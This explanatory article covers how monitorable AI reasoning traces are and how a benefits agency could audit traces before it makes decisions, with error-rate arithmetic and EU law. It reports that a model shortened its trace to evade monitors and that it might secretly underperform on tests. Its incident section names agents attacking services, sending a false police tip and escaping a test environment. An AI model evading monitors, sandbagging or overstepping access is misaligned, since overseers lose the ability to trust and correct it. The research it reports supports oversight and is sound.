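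A model that can control its trace can more easily keep things out of it. When Astra knew that a monitor was reading its trace, it sometimes wrote much less while doing something it should not, and it occasionally evaded monitors that saw only the trace. It was less successful when the forbidden task required it to write out its working. When given an unrelated mathematics problem as a side task, Astra could solve it, but a monitor that also saw its actions always noticed. However, that monitor had been told to look for irrelevant mathematics, and an auditor rarely knows so precisely what to look for.

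### What makes traces less informative?

In November, OpenAI published a study of the causes, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Its two indirect measures were controllability and "no-CoT capability", which is how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning first.

| Part of development | Effect that OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Pretraining that lowers perplexity | Better reasoning without a trace |
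| Some changes of architecture | Better reasoning without a trace |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over the trace |
| Training on text written by models | Can increase control over the trace |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

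A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lowering perplexity is the main aim of pretraining, so developers would have to give up general improvements in their models to avoid the effect in the first row of the table. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

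In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the pseudonymous researcher draganover (2026) gathered further evidence that the two go together and called on all the leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models. This correlation is hard to interpret because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. OpenAI also acknowledges that both of its measures are imperfect. A model that can solve a problem without a trace may still write an honest one, and neither measure counts how often a trace omits the factor that changed an answer.

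Some independent evidence suggests a decline. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The models answered somewhat more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes wrote in their traces that they had recognised the person, but that this was no longer visible in newer models' traces.

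Developers may be able to reverse part of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its trace is informative about its output. This stage involves no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose traces researchers had deliberately made less useful, for example by compressing them or by training the model against a monitor. Monitoring improved in all three. But a trace can be very informative about an answer and still omit its cause, as the earlier example of the hint to option B shows.

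### Is the loss worth accepting?

O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not pursue more capable models at the expense of scrutiny. They begin with the incidents of 2026. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI agents attacked the software service RubyGems, Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies.

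The Hugging Face investigation shows what traces can add to an action log, which records the systems an agent entered but not whether the agent understood that it had no permission. The agent's understanding affects what the developer should fix and who should answer for the damage. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the traces was one of the few ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened.

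There is a case for accepting less legible models. If a looped model gives equally good answers for less money, its users benefit immediately, while how much auditors lose depends on how they use the traces. Most customers of closed models never see a raw trace anyway. Auditors can still open a cited source, check a proof or run counterfactual pairs without access to the model's private reasoning. And if better pretraining is the main cause of the decline in legibility, banning recurrent depth would not stop it.

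Monitoring an agent's actions can also replace some of what is lost. Tomek Korbak, who worked on OpenAI's study, wrote that monitors that saw both Astra's actions and its traces still worked reliably. Such monitors help less when the fault is something the model fails to do. According to the Astra system card, OpenAI probably could not reliably catch the model if it tried to secretly underperform on a test. OpenAI's earlier paper *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* described monitoring traces as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

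The argument for accepting the loss is therefore strongest for work that someone can check from the outside, such as a translation or code with good tests. O'Keefe and Winter's concern matters most for agents that can do damage without supervision. Nobody can rerun an attack on another company's servers to find out why it happened, whereas a lender can rerun a loan application with a different postcode.

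## How can a trace audit be used before a decision is made?

A trace audit can help an organisation decide which of a model's outputs to issue directly and which a person should review beforehand. It works poorly as an automatic filter, because most of its flags are wrong when faults are rare. A trace also can't replace an explanation to the person affected. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a credit-scoring case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that even a detailed description of every step in an automated decision is not a sufficient explanation.

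### A review procedure for benefit claims

Suppose a public agency uses a model to recommend who should receive a housing allowance. In this invented scheme, the income limit is €1,800 a month for someone who lives alone and €2,400 for a household of two. One applicant earns €1,950 and lives with her daughter. The trace treats her as living alone, correctly calculates that she is €150 over the limit, and recommends refusal. The agency could handle this and every other claim as follows:

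1. The agency holds the recommendation, so nobody gets a letter or a payment until the audit is complete.
2. Software saves the application, the supporting documents, the current rules, the trace, the recommendation, and the model's version and settings.
3. A checker splits the trace into factual claims and compares each one with the documents. Here, the application form contradicts the claim that the applicant lives alone.
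4. Other software repeats the arithmetic and applies the rules, which an expert has already translated into code. A critic reviews the steps that code can't check.
5. If any check finds a fault or can't reach a verdict, the claim goes to a caseworker. The caseworker sees the documents and the relevant rule first, and writes down a decision before opening the trace.
6. The caseworker records the final decision, the reason for it, and whether the flag was right.
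7. Before the agency issues the other recommendations, a caseworker fully rechecks a random sample of them.

The order in step 5 matters because people tend to accept more answers after reading a model's reasoning, while sources alone can help them judge those answers. The agency would not need the model if code could decide the whole claim, so an audit like this makes sense when some judgment remains, such as whether two people who share a flat count as one household.

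Step 3 is necessary because a trace can be consistent and still answer the wrong question. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that only 32.9% of a model's failed first attempts at arithmetic word problems contained a false equation. In one attempt without a false equation, the model multiplied 16 eggs by the 3 eaten at breakfast, which the problem did not call for, and made no mistakes after that. A detector that examined only the trace passed it. The detector flagged 12% of the traces that correctly carried out a wrong plan, a lower rate than the 18.3% it flagged among correct traces. The housing trace has a similar fault, since it does correct arithmetic for the wrong household.

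None of these seven steps would reliably reveal whether the model treats applicants differently because of their names or postcodes. To detect this, the agency needs to run counterfactual pairs on many saved claims, at regular intervals and whenever the model or prompt changes. If a test finds a systematic shift, the agency would have to stop using the model for the affected claims and rerun past ones to find decisions that may need to change, because reviewing the flagged claims will not correct the shift.

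The audit can also treat groups unequally. If the critic flags valid claims more often when claimants write in a second language, those claimants will wait longer for their money even if every final decision is right. The agency should therefore compare false-alarm rates between groups.

### How many flags would be right?

The workload depends on the audit's recall and false-alarm rate, and on how many recommendations are faulty. As an illustration, the agency could use the rates of Ren and colleagues' solution-hacking detector, which had a recall of 61.2% and a false-alarm rate of about 17%. This assumes that the rates carry over to benefit claims. An audit of claims might do much better or worse, because it has to detect misread documents and misapplied rules rather than shortcuts in science problems.

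The table applies the rates to 1,000 recommendations, first with 5% of them faulty and then with 35%.

| | 5% faulty | 35% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty recommendations | 50 | 350 |
| Faults flagged | 31 | 214 |
| Faults missed | 19 | 136 |
| Sound recommendations flagged | 160 | 109 |
| Share of flags that are right | 16% | 66% |
| Share of unflagged recommendations that are faulty | 2.3% | 20% |

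If 5% were faulty, caseworkers would review 191 claims and find a fault in about one in six. At 20 minutes each, the reviews would take about 64 hours.

The second column is close to the conditions of the original test, in which experts judged about 35% of the solutions to be hacks. An agency that relied on that test would expect two out of three flags to be right.

Recall could also be lower for some types of claim. The detector's recall for chemistry is 44%, and at that rate the audit would catch 22 of the 50 faulty recommendations and miss 28.

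### Estimating what the audit missed

The agency can count the faults that its caseworkers confirm, but not the ones the audit missed. It can use the random sample in step 7 to estimate how many there are. The caseworker should decide each sampled claim from the documents, without seeing the trace or the recommendation, because a caseworker who reads the trace could repeat the audit's mistake.

Suppose a caseworker rechecks 200 of the 809 unflagged recommendations and finds five faults. That is 2.5%, which suggests about 20 faults among all 809. The estimated recall is then

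31 / (31 + 20) = 61%

Five faults are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for the fault rate is about 0.8% to 5.7%, which corresponds to between 7 and 46 missed faults and a recall of 40% to 82%. If the agency repeats the exercise every month and finds 56 faults in 2,400 claims over a year, the range for recall narrows to about 57% to 69%. These ranges treat the number of faults caught as exact, so the true uncertainty is somewhat greater.

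An agency that worries most about wrongful refusals can sample refusals at a higher rate than approvals, but it then has to estimate the faults in each group separately. Suppose the 809 unflagged recommendations are 150 refusals and 659 approvals, and a caseworker rechecks 100 of each. If the caseworker finds four faulty refusals and one faulty approval, the estimates are about six faulty refusals and seven faulty approvals, or 13 in all. Scaling up the five faults as one group would give about 20.

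### When is a review worth the delay?

A review costs staff time and makes the applicant wait, so it is worth doing only if it is likely enough to prevent a costly mistake. The agency should send a claim to a caseworker if

p × d × L > C + (1 − p) × s × M

Here p is the probability that the recommendation is faulty, d is the share of faults that caseworkers correct, and L is the cost of issuing a faulty decision. On the other side, C is the cost of the review, including the delay. Caseworkers also sometimes change a sound recommendation into a wrong decision, so s is how often they do this and M is what it costs. Rearranging the formula gives the lowest probability at which a review is worthwhile:

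p = (C + sM) / (dL + sM)

Suppose a review costs €30, of which €20 is staff time and €10 is a value placed on the applicant's wait. A wrong decision of either kind costs €400. Caseworkers correct 60% of faults and spoil 2% of sound recommendations. The threshold for review is then (30 + 8) / (240 + 8), or 15.3%. About 16% of flagged recommendations are faulty, so reviewing them is barely worthwhile. If caseworkers corrected only 50% of faults, the threshold would rise to 18.3% and the reviews would cost more than they saved.

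Wrongful refusals may cost far more, since someone who can't pay the rent may lose their home. If L is €4,000 for a refusal and the other figures stay the same, the threshold drops to 1.6%, which is below the 2.3% fault rate among unflagged recommendations. If unflagged refusals are faulty about that often, a caseworker should review every refusal, and the audit can only help decide which to review first.

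These calculations depend on the monetary value assigned to hardship, which the agency and the applicants may disagree about. The cost of delay also rises when reviews pile up, because each extra case makes other applicants wait longer. The formula then gives a higher threshold, and more faults get through. Instead of reviewing fewer claims, the agency could reduce the cost of delay by making provisional payments while people wait.

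### What EU law requires

The Court of Justice of the European Union explains that under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for explicit consent, for decisions necessary for a contract, and for decisions authorised by a law that includes suitable safeguards. In the procedure above, a caseworker decides the flagged claims, but most unflagged refusals would go out without a human decision. The agency would therefore need either a law that allows this or a person to decide every refusal.

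The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and those that lenders use to assess people's credit. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the rules for these uses from August 2026 to December 2027.

| Article of the AI Act | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can automatically record events in a log | 2 December 2027 |
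| 14 | The system's design allows people to oversee it | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | The organisation using the system assigns competent people to oversee it, keeps the logs and informs the people affected | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | The organisation using the system explains a decision to an affected person who asks | Unclear |

Systems already in use before December 2027 come under the Act only if their design changes significantly after that date. But public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes, so a benefits agency with an older system could have until then.

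The amendment leaves the start date for Article 86 unclear. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended timetable, under which the Act applies from 2 August 2026 except for listed parts. Article 86 is not among them, so on a literal reading it already applies. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The exemption for older systems also suggests a later date, which seems the more natural reading.

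None of these articles expressly requires an organisation to save a reasoning trace. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the system to allow automatic recording of "events", and its *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months. If only the supplier can read the raw trace, the agency may have little to keep beyond the summary and the record of inputs and outputs. Six months may be too short if an applicant can appeal later, so the agency should set a longer period where data protection law allows it.

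Ordinary system logs may not show whether human oversight worked. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for decisions that people and AI make together, because many serious failures come from how people delegate and oversee the work. The caseworker's notes in step 6 would fill some of this gap, especially if they record what the caseworker saw and in what order.

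The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause this bias. An agency could therefore warn its caseworkers about automation bias and still give them a screen that shows the model's recommendation first.

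If counterfactual tests found discrimination, the organisation using the system might have to suspend it. Under Article 26, an organisation that has reason to think a high-risk system may present a risk must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. Regulation 2026/1744 also allows organisations to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that this permission already applies and does not oblige anyone to test. Auditors often don't need such data for counterfactual pairs, because they can invent the attribute, but they usually need it to compare false-alarm rates between real groups.

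### Would handing over the trace be enough?

The case behind the court's ruling began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, but the information she received suggested that her credit was very good.

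The court ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of all the steps would be enough. The court added that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far a change in CK's data would have changed the result.

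A raw trace would usually fail by the ruling's reasoning because it is neither concise nor easy to follow, though the ruling was not about language models. A summary is shorter, but it does not describe the procedure actually applied if it omits a factor that changed the decision. An organisation that has checked only the argument in a trace can't promise that the trace meets this part of the standard.

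The European Commission's *Article 86* gives a slightly different right, to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation should let people recognise when someone has violated their rights. A letter to the housing applicant could do this in a few sentences:

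> We refused your claim because your income is €1,950 a month and we treated you as living alone. The limit for one person is €1,800. If your income were €1,800 or less, or if you lived with one other person, you would have qualified.

The applicant would see at once that the agency had overlooked her daughter, an error she might never find in a ten-page trace. Before sending the letter, the agency should rerun the claim with each change to confirm that the model would recommend approval. These reruns would not rule out other influences, such as her postcode.

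Trade secrets do not justify a blanket refusal to explain. If an organisation believes an explanation would reveal one, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. A judge might read a raw trace that the applicant never receives. The court also held that complexity does not excuse an organisation from explaining. That would presumably apply to an agency whose model supplier hides the trace, so the agency should settle access to the traces before it signs the contract.

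The amended AI Act may give regulators another way to obtain traces. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a national authority that can't get the information it needs about the general-purpose model behind a high-risk system can ask the EU's AI Office for help. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. The provision does not mention traces or give the national authority a right to see them.

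The GDPR rules could change, since the EU was also considering amendments to them in 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that these amendments were still under negotiation when the AI Act changes took effect.

### Evidence from real decisions

Three studies in medicine, public benefits and credit come close to real decisions, but none measured whether reviewing traces before a decision led to fewer wrong decisions for patients, claimants or borrowers. The radiologists who read GPT-4's reasoning judged real cases, but in an experiment rather than while treating patients. The study of California's food-assistance programme tested official reasons from past disputes, not reasoning traces. The loan study tested models on sets of applications outside a working lender.

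An agency could measure this with a trial that randomly divides incoming claims into two groups and has caseworkers review the same number in each. The trace audit would choose which claims they review in one group, and the agency would choose at random in the other. The random group is needed because any human review will catch some faults. If 50 of every 1,000 recommendations were faulty, a random 191 would include about 10 faulty ones, compared with 31 among the 191 chosen by the audit.

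If caseworkers corrected 60% of the faults they saw, about 44 faulty decisions per 1,000 would remain after random review and about 32 after the audit. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the agency would need about 3,600 claims in each group. It would also have to establish the right decision for every claim, or for a large random sample.

Counting successful appeals would be cheaper but misleading. People who receive an allowance by mistake have no reason to appeal, and some people who are wrongly refused never do. An audit that caused more wrongful approvals could therefore seem to improve the agency's decisions.
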